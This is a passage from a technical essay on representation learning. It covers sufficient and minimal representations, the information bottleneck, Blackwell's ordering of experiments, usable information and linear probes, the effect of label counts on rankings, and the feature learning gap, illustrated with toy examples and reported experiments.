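and minimal if I(X;Z) is as small as it can be for a sufficient representation. These conditions agree with the ones we started from, I(X;Y|Z) = 0 and the smallest possible I(X;Z|Y). The encoder computes Z from X alone, perhaps with some added noise, so Z can't contain anything about Y that X lacks. The information about Y in the input then splits into two parts:

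I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

The first part is what the encoder kept and the second is what it lost, so Z is sufficient exactly when the loss is zero. The bits that Z keeps about the input split in a similar way:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

For a sufficient Z, the first term on the right is fixed at I(X;Y), so the only way to reduce I(X;Z) is to drop bits that have nothing to do with the target.

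The first of these two equations also proves the data processing inequality. Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

and no processing of an input can add information about the target. In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, the information about the target stays the same or falls from layer to layer. This sounds wrong, because the last layer of a trained network is usually far more useful than the first. But mutual information measures what we could learn from Z if we already knew how representations and answers go together. The later layers make the answer easier to find, and mutual information doesn't measure ease.

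Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. If a statistic T is sufficient, so is T together with any other statistic, as the MIT lecture notes *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) point out. For example, the whole picture is sufficient for naming the shape, but 6 of its 9 bits are unnecessary.

Making a sufficient representation minimal also makes it invariant to nuisances. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the target, such as colour when the task is to name the shape. They prove that a sufficient representation contains at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. For an encoder that outputs shape and colour, this bound is 5 − 3 = 2 bits, and colour accounts for both. For the shape encoder it is zero, so the output can't depend on colour, position or any combination of the two, and nobody has to list the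 nuisances in advance. Neuroscientists usually test for invariance to one known nuisance at a time. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) proposes that they instead look for groups of neurons whose activity is both sufficient for a task and minimal.

These conditions determine which inputs an encoder may treat alike, but not the format of the representation. For example, eight separate shape features and a single number from 1 to 8 are both minimal and sufficient for naming the shape.

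### The information bottleneck

Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, according to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), and even where one exists we might accept a small loss of relevant information for a much shorter description. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this trade-off into an objective. We choose the encoder, that is, the probability of each representation z given each input x, to minimise

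L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that the representation keeps about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number of those bits that concern the target. We want the first to be small and the second to be large. The multiplier β sets how many bits about the input we are willing to keep for one bit about the target. If β is zero, the best encoder gives every input the same representation. As β grows, the best encoder keeps finer distinctions between inputs.

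When the task is to name the shape, a constant encoder scores 0, the shape encoder scores 3 − 3β and the whole picture scores 9 − 3β, where lower is better. The constant encoder wins when β is below 1, and the shape encoder wins when it is above 1. No intermediate encoder beats both, because the picture determines the shape with certainty, so each bit of information about the shape requires keeping exactly one bit about the picture.

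To see the trade-off when the target is uncertain, suppose that the pictures show toys and the task is to predict whether a customer will buy one. Two of the eight shapes sell 90% of the time, two sell 80%, two 20% and two 10%. Colour and position make no difference to sales.

| Encoder | Bits about the picture | Bits about the sale | Lowest L of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | below 2.6 |
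| Popular or unpopular | 1 | 0.390 | between 2.6 and 70 |
| Chance of a sale (four groups) | 2 | 0.405 | above 70 |
| Shape | 3 | 0.405 | never |

The encoder with four groups is minimal and sufficient. It merges the two shapes in each pair, since they have the same chance of selling, and it keeps everything that helps to predict a sale. But its second bit adds only 0.014 bits of information about the target, so we would keep it only if we valued relevant information very highly. Tishby and colleagues accept that this trade-off has no single right solution, so we have to choose β, the weight on relevant information.

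The relevant features depend on the target, which someone has to choose. Tishby and colleagues use the example of a speech recording, which has different relevant features depending on whether the target is a transcript of the words or the identity of the speaker. The older theory of lossy compression required someone to say in advance how bad each kind of distortion would be. Tishby and colleagues argued that an arbitrary choice of distortion measure is really an arbitrary choice of features. Their method instead derives the distortion measure from the chosen target. This is an improvement because people can often collect transcripts when they couldn't write down a formula for what matters in a sound.

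Achille and Soatto write the bottleneck objective as H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z). The original objective puts β on the other term, so a small β in their version corresponds to a large β in the original. The standard loss for training classifiers estimates H(Y|Z), so minimising the bottleneck objective amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty for each bit that the representation keeps about the input. This does not establish whether the penalty also reduces the error on new inputs.

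### Adding tasks to the list

An encoder often has to serve several tasks. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, extend the definition to a family of tasks in which each input has one correct answer to each task. Two inputs count as the same if every task in the family gives them the same answer. This sorts the inputs into classes, and the coarsest sufficient state for the family is an encoder that outputs the class of the input and nothing more. The reasoning takes three steps:

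1. The state is sufficient. All the inputs in a class have the same answer to each task, so a readout can look up the answer from the class.
2. No sufficient encoder is coarser. If an encoder gives two inputs the same representation, any readout has to give them the same answer. When the encoder is sufficient for every task, those answers are all correct, so the two inputs belong to the same class. A sufficient encoder may split a class, but it can't merge two classes.
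3. Adding tasks can only refine the state. If two inputs share a class after we add some tasks, they have the same answer to every task on the longer list. They therefore have the same answer to every task on the original list, and they shared a class before. New tasks can split classes but can't merge them.

Naming the shape divides the pictures into 8 classes of 64, which takes 3 bits. If we also name the colour, there are 32 classes of 16 and we need 5 bits. Adding position puts every picture in its own class, and we need all 9 bits. A new task may also need no extra bits. For example, an encoder that is sufficient for naming the shape is also sufficient for telling whether the shape has corners.

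A few tasks can be enough to require everything. If we number the pictures from 0 to 511 in nine-digit binary, the nine yes–no questions "is the first digit 1?", "is the second digit 1?" and so on separate all of them. Randomly chosen tasks also soon separate every pair. Any two pictures have the same answer on half of all yes–no tasks, so the chance that 27 random tasks all fail to separate a particular pair is 1 in 2²⁷. There are 130,816 pairs, so the chance that any pair remains unseparated is below 1 in 1,000. If we thought all labellings equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, we would need to keep the whole picture to handle about two dozen tasks.

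An encoder that loses a distinction the task needs may lose very little accuracy. If it gives two of the 512 pictures the same representation and the task requires different answers for them, the readout has to get one of the two wrong, an error of about 0.2%. Meng and colleagues give the general formula for the lowest possible error, which is the average over representations of 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer given that representation.

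The loss can also be severe, as when someone reuses the shape encoder to name colours. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, describe how this happens in contrastive learning, a kind of self-supervised learning in which an encoder learns what two views of the same thing have in common. A video and its soundtrack, for example, share enough information to recognise a person but not to track an object. An encoder that keeps only this shared information discards the object's position.

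### When one encoder is better for every decision

The features a task needs also depend on how we measure error. In the toy example, someone who only wants to predict as many sales correctly as possible doesn't need the second bit, because the one-bit "popular or unpopular" encoder and the four-group encoder are both right 85% of the time. But suppose the penalty is 5 for wrongly predicting a sale and 1 for wrongly predicting no sale. It is then best to predict a sale only for the shapes that sell 90% of the time. The four-group encoder makes this possible, with an average penalty of 0.40 per toy. The lowest average penalty possible with the one-bit encoder is 0.45.

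Bahadur (1955), in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, proved that under certain structural conditions, decision rules that use only a statistic T can match the rules that use all the data if and only if T is sufficient. A sufficient representation is therefore safe to use even if we don't yet know how serious each kind of mistake will be.

Comparing two encoders that both lose information is harder. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studies this problem for experiments, meaning any observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. An encoder's output is one example. The paper adopts a demanding definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any set of actions and losses, every pattern of expected losses across the possible states that can be achieved with the second can also be achieved with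 the first.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the resulting theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

- We can produce the second observation from the first, possibly by adding noise, without looking at the state of the world again. Statisticians call this garbling.
- Every strategy that is possible with the second observation is also possible with the first.
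- Every decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever their prior beliefs and losses.

*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats sufficiency as the special case of this scheme in which we compute one observation from the other without adding noise.

Garbling can't help, because someone who has the better observation can always garble it themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). The converse took longer to prove. In 1951, Blackwell proved it only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction.

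*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof, for the finite case, that if the second observation is not a garbling of the first, then the second is strictly better for some decision. The proof uses a decision problem with one action for each value of the second observation. Someone who sees that observation can always take the matching action, which gives a table of the probability of each action in each state. Someone who sees only the first observation cannot produce this table, because doing so would be a way of garbling the first observation into the second. The tables they can produce form a convex set, because choosing between two strategies at random is also a strategy. A flat boundary can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it, and the coefficients of that boundary can be used as payoffs. With those payoffs, the second observation is strictly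 better than the first.

For the pictures, an encoder that outputs shape and colour is at least as good as the shape encoder for every task, because we can drop the colour. No such comparison is possible between encoders that each keep only one property:

| Encoder | Bits kept | Best accuracy at naming the shape | The colour | The position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 3 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
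| Colour only | 2 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.25% |
| Position only | 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Whole picture | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We can't work out the colour from the shape or the shape from the colour, with or without noise, so each encoder is best for some task. The position encoder keeps the most bits of the three, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know the shape, so we can't rank the encoders by counting bits either.

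Rauh and colleagues give an example where extra bits are a poor guide even though both observations bear on the decision. We can put it in terms of a race. Horse A wins with probability 3/8, B with probability 3/8 and C with probability 1/4. A gambler can bet only on B or C, and wins 1 for a correct bet. Each of two tipsters sends one of two signals, with equal probability:

| Signal | Chance that A wins | B wins | C wins | Chance that the best bet wins |
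|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tipster, signal 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First tipster, signal 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second tipster, signal 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second tipster, signal 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second tipster provides 0.66 bits of information about the winner, and the first provides only 0.31. But the gambler wins half the time with the first tipster and only 3/8 of the time with the second. Much of the second tipster's information is about horse A.

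Blackwell's ranking is therefore only partial, and most pairs of encoders that lose different things can't be ranked against each other. The whole picture ranks at least as high as any encoder's representation, because we can compute the representation from the picture. An encoder can match the whole picture on every task only if it is lossless, meaning that we can recover the picture from the representation.

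### Encoders that match on one task and differ on the next

If an encoder's value depends on later tasks, its score on its training task should be a poor guide to how reusable it is. Meng and colleagues tested this by training one group of encoders on a source task alone and another on the same task plus predicting a "candidate state", a label containing distinctions that the researchers expected later tasks to need. They then discarded the readouts from training, froze the encoders and fitted new readouts to new tasks. They measured "low-shot reuse" as the average score with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled examples per state.

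One set of experiments used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In nine matched pairs of encoders, source-task scores differed by an average of 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1. In low-shot reuse, the encoders trained with the candidate state scored 0.1718 higher. When the source task was ordinary classification, the source accuracies were again close, at 0.7535 and 0.7602, and the difference in reuse was 0.0768.

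The extra training target doesn't always make encoders better. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, all the encoders solved the source task perfectly. On 1,004 new rules, however, the encoders trained with the candidate state did slightly worse, with a low-shot score of 0.6040 against 0.6410, and they did worse in all five repetitions. Meng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the new tasks needing different distinctions. So neither a perfect score on the source task nor the training method determined which encoder was more reusable.

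To test whether planning for later tasks helps, the researchers used a controlled setting with three candidate states: match, mismatch and unknown. Each new task applied a rule to two inputs at once, such as whether either was a match or whether both had the same state. Four rules and six possible combinations of states gave 24 cases. In each round, the researchers withheld one combination from the training of both the encoder and the new readout, then tested on it. They excluded three cases that the readout would have failed even if given the true states.

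With few labels, encoders trained with the candidate state scored 0.1715 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.0986 to 0.2591). With full supervision the gain was 0.0241 (−0.0260 to 0.0992). This interval includes zero, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any advantage remains when labels are plentiful. Having a second training target doesn't by itself explain the gain with few labels, because encoders trained to predict random states, or the true states shuffled between inputs, scored 0.58 and 0.66 lower, respectively, than those trained on the true ones.

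A further experiment on CIFAR-100 varied how many distinctions the extra target contained. The classes come in groups of five, such as five kinds of fish or flower. At the lowest of five levels, all the classes in a group counted as one, and at the highest, all five were separate. The average score on later tasks rose at every step, from 0.267 to 0.321 for one network design and from 0.281 to 0.326 for another, although all the encoders met the same standard on the source task. We would expect this if the later tasks depended on distinctions that the source task didn't need.

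These results support the claim that reusability depends on the tasks, but they aren't a clean test of sufficiency. If the encoders trained only on the source task had discarded the necessary distinctions, no number of labels would have recovered them. But in the controlled setting, most of the gap seems to have closed once labels were plentiful, so those encoders had probably kept much of what the new tasks needed, in a form that was hard to learn from with few examples.

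### Pixels pass every test

The same difficulty appears when we use the theory to evaluate the raw input. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) calls the identity function, which outputs the image unchanged, a trivial sufficient statistic. No encoder's output can have more information about any target than the pixels do (the data processing inequality) or be better than the pixels for any decision (Blackwell's theorem).

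If the task is only to name the shape, the pixels are not minimal, because they keep 6 bits that the task doesn't need. But if the family of tasks includes naming the shape, the colour and the position, the coarsest sufficient state has 9 bits. The pixels also carry 9 bits, even though they take up 30,000 numbers, so they are minimal and sufficient for the whole family.

Yet researchers don't usually consider pixels good features, and they train encoders because pixels are hard to use. An encoder that outputs shape, colour and position as 28 separate yes–no features keeps the same 9 bits, so it is only as good as the pixels under every definition in this section. These definitions all assume an ideal readout, one that can compute any function and doesn't have to learn how inputs relate to answers.

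## The same information in a more usable form

A representation can be better than the pixels it came from only if the readout has limits. The readout may be able to compute only some functions, or have only a few labelled examples to learn from. The best representation therefore depends on both the task and these limits.

### Two rings and a straight line

Suppose points lie on two rings centred on the origin, an inner ring of radius 1 and an outer ring of radius 2. A point is equally likely to be on either ring, points are spread evenly around each ring, and the task is to say which ring a point is on.

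If the features are the coordinates x and y, a linear readout can only divide the plane with a straight line and give one answer on each side. The best line just touches the inner ring and has a third of the outer ring on its far side. The readout labels that third "outer" and everything else "inner", so its accuracy is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or two-thirds.

Now let the encoder output x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. This is 1 on the inner ring and 4 on the outer one, so a threshold of 2.5 classifies every point correctly. By the data processing inequality, the encoder can't have added information. It has discarded some, because the point's direction can't be recovered from x² + y².

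Given enough labelled points, a readout that could square its inputs would do as well with x and y as with the squared distance. With few labels, the squared distance is still better, because two labelled points, one from each ring, are enough to place a threshold halfway between 1 and 4. A readout that copies the label of the nearest labelled point can also solve the task from x and y, but it needs labelled points all the way round both rings.

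### Information relative to a class of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. We first choose a predictive family V, the set of readouts we are willing to use. Each readout f takes a representation z and gives a probability f(y|z) to every possible answer y. Its penalty is −log₂ f(y|z) for the correct answer, which is zero if it was certain and right, and large if it was confident and wrong. Write H_V(Y|Z) for the lowest average penalty that readouts in V can reach or approach, and H_V(Y) for the lowest they can reach while ignoring the input. The usable information is the difference:

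I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

The family V has to include readouts that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

For the rings, let V be logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Ignoring the input gives a loss of 1 bit per point, and using x and y doesn't reduce it at all. The rings look the same from every direction, so rotating the weights by any angle leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is a convex function of the weights, so the average of several equally good settings is at least as good as each of them. The average over all angles is zero, and zero weights ignore the input, so no weights can do better than ignoring it.

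| Features | Mutual information with the ring | Usable by logistic regression | Best accuracy with one straight cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| x and y | 1 bit | 0 bits | 67% |
| x² + y² | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The straight line that was right two-thirds of the time is no use here because a logistic readout's confidence increases with distance from its line. The points it would most confidently place on the inner ring are actually on the far side of the outer ring.

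Processing can increase usable information because the proof of the data processing inequality relies on an unrestricted readout. If a readout f works well on a processed input t(x), then the function that computes t and then applies f works equally well on x itself. When every function is allowed, this combined function is allowed too, so processing can't help. But when only linear functions are allowed, "square, add and compare with a threshold" is excluded, even though its last step is allowed.

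Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, in violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the feature as making existing information more usable without creating any new information. The inequality still holds, because it is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that usable information also has a direction, because it may be easy to predict Y from Z but hard to predict Z from Y. Modern cryptography, for example, depends on functions that are quick to compute but impractical to reverse.

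Some familiar statistics are special cases of usable information. If the target is a number and V consists of linear predictions with bell-shaped errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure for inputs with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample size halves the error. But we have to choose V, and different choices can give different rankings.

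*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this approach from single targets to whole datasets. It defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever that observer can't predict. For example, the output of a pseudorandom number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produces it. But an observer with limited time and no access to the seed can't predict the output, so it counts as noise. Under this definition, too, a deterministic transformation of a dataset can increase how much such an observer can learn from it.

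### Linear probes

Researchers commonly measure usability with a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the features of a frozen network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports probe results for ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. No block can add information about the class, so the error falls because the blocks put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

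Part of that improvement comes from the method. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to a single number. The input has three colour channels and the last block has 2,048, so the probe at the input received only three numbers. It would probably have done better with all the pixels.

Features can become more usable without any learning. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's test error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% on the features produced by random weights. Most of the gain came from the first nonlinear step. So a low probe error alone is not evidence that training produced the useful features.

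Baker and colleagues point out that a linear probe assumes both a task and a format. The format matters for image models because many of them divide a picture into patches and compute a separate vector for each, while a standard probe uses one summary vector for the whole picture. This suits models whose training produces such a summary. Models that learn by filling in hidden patches spread their useful information over the patch vectors, so a researcher who used only the standard probe would underrate them. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares probes that learn how much weight to give each patch and then apply a linear classifier to the weighted average. The paper's own version consistently beats the standard probe across benchmarks and types of training.

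Changing the readout can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the input is two independent fair bits, and the task is to say whether they differ. One encoder keeps both bits and the other keeps only the answer. An unrestricted readout is always right with either encoder. A linear readout is always right with the second, but with the first it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. The encoder with more information is therefore worse for this task and this readout, although it is better for recovering the first bit.

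Using a more powerful readout does not settle whether a representation is good, because a powerful enough readout can do the encoder's work itself. For example, *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier researchers in language processing had to restrict either the probe or the number of labels before they could tell trained representations from random ones.

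### Rankings that depend on the number of labels

Whitney and colleagues give an example in which which representation is better depends only on how many labels we have. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label indicates whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset are 1. One encoder outputs the label with a fixed chance of error, and the other outputs the raw bits.

If d = 100 and the noisy label has an error rate of 10%, copying it is right 90% of the time, however many labelled examples we have. With ten examples, we can do little better than guess from the raw bits, because a vast number of subsets fit the ten labels equally well. But each example gives an equation that the secret subset must satisfy. With 110 examples, the chance that the equations fail to identify the subset is below 1 in 1,000, and once we know the subset, we are always right.

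The same reversal occurs with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the pixels, the features of a network trained on small photographs, and the output of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the digits and reconstruct them. The loss is the same kind of penalty as before, but with natural logarithms, so assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of 2.30.

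| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |
| Photograph features | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

The autoencoder is the best representation with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936. Mutual information corresponds to the extreme case of unlimited labels and a readout that can compute anything, where no representation beats the pixels.

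Whitney and colleagues propose that we instead choose the loss we would accept and count the labels needed to reach it, as in the last column. With only 60 labels, we would learn only that every representation needs more than 60, so we would not pick a winner too early. The count still depends on which readout we train, how we train it, and which loss we choose. At a loss of 0.7, for example, the autoencoder would be ahead.

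Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, measured this trade-off in 169 self-supervised encoders. They divided the error of a linear probe on ImageNet into four parts. Two were small: the limits of the architecture and the encoder's failure to generalise. The other two were usability error, which would remain even if the probe had unlimited labels, and the probe's generalisation error, which comes from having a limited number of labels.

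An encoder trained with SwAV had more usable features than one trained with MSN, but its probes generalised worse. SwAV's accuracy was 76% to MSN's 74% with all the ImageNet labels, but only 37% to MSN's 63% with three labels per class. Usability was the largest source of error in the field until about 2019, when probe generalisation took its place. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the encoders themselves, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but a formula based on their error estimates predicted accuracy well at label counts they had not used to fit it.

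### Reversible changes that ruin a representation

Even an exactly reversible change may make a representation useless. Meng and colleagues applied reversible transformations to the output of frozen encoders, then measured how well new readouts trained on few examples could use the transformed output.

| Transformation of the representation | Low-shot reuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One transformation for all inputs | 0.4099 |
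| One of two, depending on the input | 0.3449 |
| One of four | 0.2679 |
| One of eight | 0.1836 |
| Varies from input to input | 0.0154 |
| Any of these, then undone | 0.4096 |

The order was the same for all three encoders tested, and undoing the transformations recovered the original vectors exactly. The eight shape features from the earlier example show what went wrong. If we swap the first two features for every picture, a new readout learns the new order. But if we shuffle the features differently for each picture, a 1 in third place may mean a triangle in one picture and a circle in the next, and no single set of weights can be right for both.

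Meng and colleagues describe the information as recoverable throughout. This is true for anyone who knows which transformation was applied to each input, but the readout was not given this key. If we shuffle the eight shape features at random for each picture, the result has no mutual information with the shape unless the shuffle is known. The drop from 0.4096 to 0.0154 could therefore reflect information that was missing without the key, as well as information that was present but in an awkward format. Because there are only eight possible transformations, lacking the key can remove at most 3 bits of information about the target.

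The second row of the table also needs qualifying, because the effect of a shared reversible change depends on the readout. Such a change is harmless to an unrestricted readout. A linear readout can compensate for any shared reversible change that is linear, but other changes can greatly affect its accuracy. For example, replacing x and y with squared distance and direction is reversible and the same for every point, yet it raises a linear readout's accuracy on the rings from 67% to 100%.

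### The feature learning gap

All these comparisons take the encoder as given. To measure what a network gained by learning its features, Göring and colleagues compare it with a fixed-feature version that they build from a kernel.

A kernel is a rule that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input by combining the training examples' answers, weighted according to these scores. Every neural network has its own kernel, the neural tangent kernel. To compute it, we record for each input how much the untrained network's output would change if we nudged each weight slightly. These sensitivities are the input's features, and two inputs are similar if their lists of sensitivities match. If the sensitivities stayed the same during training, the network would behave like a linear readout on them. The kernel method therefore shows what the same architecture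 could do with the features it had at the start.

The feature learning gap for m training examples is the difference between the two test errors:

gap(m) = error of the kernel − error of the network

Göring and colleagues first measured it on a "staircase" function. The input is 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target adds up eight products of these numbers:

z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₁ + z₀z₄ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇

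In this order, each term introduces exactly one new number, so a network can find the relevant numbers step by step. A method with fixed features that treats all 30 numbers alike cannot do this. The last term is one of 2,035,800 possible products of seven numbers, and the fixed features do not distinguish it from the others.

With few examples, the network and its kernel did about equally badly. From roughly 1,000 examples onwards, the network's error was smaller by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two errors fell at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the starting kernel suits the target. The kernels of image networks are already biased towards smooth, local patterns, which help to classify photographs. The gap therefore depends on the network, the target and the sample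 size together.

### Strong feature learning is not always good

One intuitive measure of feature learning is how far the features moved during training. Göring and colleagues tested several such measures by training networks on the true labels and on shuffled ones. A network can only memorise shuffled labels, so a measure of feature quality should give clearly different values in the two cases.

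The first measure compares the network's kernel before and after training. On CIFAR-10, it gave similar results for true and shuffled labels. On the staircase function, it rose only for the true labels, from about 3,000 examples onwards. But when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared and the test error stayed about the same.

The second measure counts how many of the last layer's leading features are needed to account for 95% of what the network computes. A small number indicates strong feature learning, but the measure did not separate true from shuffled labels on either dataset. A third kind of measure, which assesses how far each feature has its own direction, showed a promising pattern in the first layer after 20,000 staircase examples, but the pattern faded in deeper layers and depended on the training settings. The two networks' test losses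 differed greatly, at 0.0000002 for the true labels and 6.4 for the shuffled ones.

These results make sense because a network has to change its features to memorise arbitrary labels, just as it does to fit real ones, so we can't tell from the size of the change whether it was useful. A network whose starting features already suit the task can also generalise well while hardly changing them.

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the strength of feature learning by multiplying the network's output by a constant c and adjusting the learning rate to match, so that a smaller c forces the features to change more. They trained four standard image networks on CIFAR-100 until each had fitted almost all its training examples. An intermediate strength was best for all four, contrary to the common belief that stronger feature learning generalises better if training goes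 on long enough. In one network, the best test accuracy was 59.76% with c = 1/16, compared with 53.57% at the default of c = 1, with the learning rate tuned for both. Accuracy fell when c was reduced below 1/16.

To explain this, Yeom and colleagues analyse a two-layer network that has to separate two overlapping clouds of points. When feature learning is strong, the neurons first turn towards a direction determined by the training data, while the loss hardly changes. Their outputs then grow enough to fit the labels. The bound on test error has one term for over-alignment, which grows when feature learning is too strong, and another for overfitting, which grows when it is too weak. The best strength balances the two terms and depends on the data.

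The proof covers a much simpler network than those in the experiments and assumes that the training points are unusually easy to separate. But the experiments support the same trade-off in deep networks. In another test, the researchers made the task harder by letting computer-generated pictures of dogs vary in more independent ways, and choosing the right strength then helped more.

Multiplying the output had little effect on the staircase error but a larger effect on CIFAR-100. The results don't conflict, since the tasks and networks differ, but neither supports a general rule that more feature learning means better features.

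### How much of the circularity remains

The feature learning gap avoids the circularity of calling features good just because the network generalises. A claim about the gap specifies a target, a sample size and a baseline, and it can be false even if the network generalises well. For example, with up to about 10,000 training images, the CIFAR-10 network did little better than its kernel, so its learned features contributed little to its performance.

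Whether features count as good can depend on the baseline. Random layers reduced Alain and Bengio's probe error on digits from 8% to 2%, so random features are good compared with pixels. But they would show no improvement over the network's own kernel, because the kernel already includes them.

But the gap measures the benefit of learned features without explaining it, and usable information has a similar limitation. H_V(Y|Z) is the error, in bits, of the best readout in the family. A low value guarantees that a good readout exists, but not that a learner with three labels per class will find it, as the comparison between SwAV and MSN shows.

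To explain the error, we need some other property of the features that predicts it. Göring and colleagues report two such properties. One is the share of the target that lies along the directions the starting kernel favours, which correctly predicts that the kernel will do well on CIFAR-10 and badly on the staircase function. The other is a variant of their second measure that counts the features needed to approximate the true target, rather than those needed to reproduce what the network computes. This count follows the network's test error closely as the training set grows. Both calculations require the target. The researchers could write it down for the staircase function, but for photographs we have to estimate it from labelled examples, and how reliable that estimate is again depends on how many we have.

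## When discarding irrelevant information improves generalisation

Extra information never hurts an ideal readout, which can ignore whatever the task doesn't need. But a readout fitted to examples has to learn from them what to ignore. When examples are few, it helps if the encoder has already removed the irrelevant information, because the readout then has much less to learn. The benefit ranges from none to very large, depending mainly on the learner.

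### A lookup table with fewer entries

Suppose the task is to name the shape and the learner is a lookup table. The table stores the correct label for each distinct representation in the training set. If a new picture's representation has no entry, the learner guesses and is right one time in eight.

Let the encoder sort the pictures into m equally likely groups, with only one shape in each group. The chance that n randomly drawn training pictures all miss the group of a new picture is (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, and the guess is then wrong seven times in eight. So

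accuracy = 1 − 7/8 × (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

An encoder that keeps everything has m = 512. After 50 training pictures, the probability that a new picture has no entry in the table is (511/512)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.907, and accuracy is about 21%. The shape encoder has m = 8, which lowers that probability to (7/8)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0013 and raises accuracy to 99.9%.

| What the encoder keeps | Groups | Accuracy after 50 pictures | Pictures needed for 99% accuracy |
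|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8 | 99.9% | 34 |
| Shape and colour | 32 | 82% | 141 |
| Shape and position | 128 | 41% | 571 |
| Everything | 512 | 21% | 2,288 |

Each discarded bit roughly halves the number of training pictures needed, because each stored label then covers twice as many pictures.

But a lookup table is an extreme case, because it treats even two red squares in neighbouring positions as unrelated. Now suppose a learner sees the whole picture but assumes that the label depends on just one of the three properties. It can rule out colour once it sees two pictures with the same colour but different labels, and it can rule out position the same way. After ten pictures, there is about a 5% chance that it hasn't ruled out position. After 50, the chance is below 1 in 10³⁰. Once it has ruled out both, the learner needs only one example of each shape, so its accuracy after 50 pictures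 is 99.9%, the same as with the shape encoder.

Discarding colour and position in advance barely helps this learner. The gap between 21% and 99.9% came from giving irrelevant information to a learner that had no assumptions about what might be irrelevant.

### Many irrelevant features

Practical learners fall between these extremes. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out where two common ones fall. Both are versions of logistic regression that discourage large weights, so that the classifier doesn't use irrelevant features to fit chance patterns in the training set. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L2 the sum of their squares.

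Suppose some good classifier uses only a few of the n features. Ng proved that with the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to do nearly as well as that classifier grows only in proportion to log n. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles log n, so it roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

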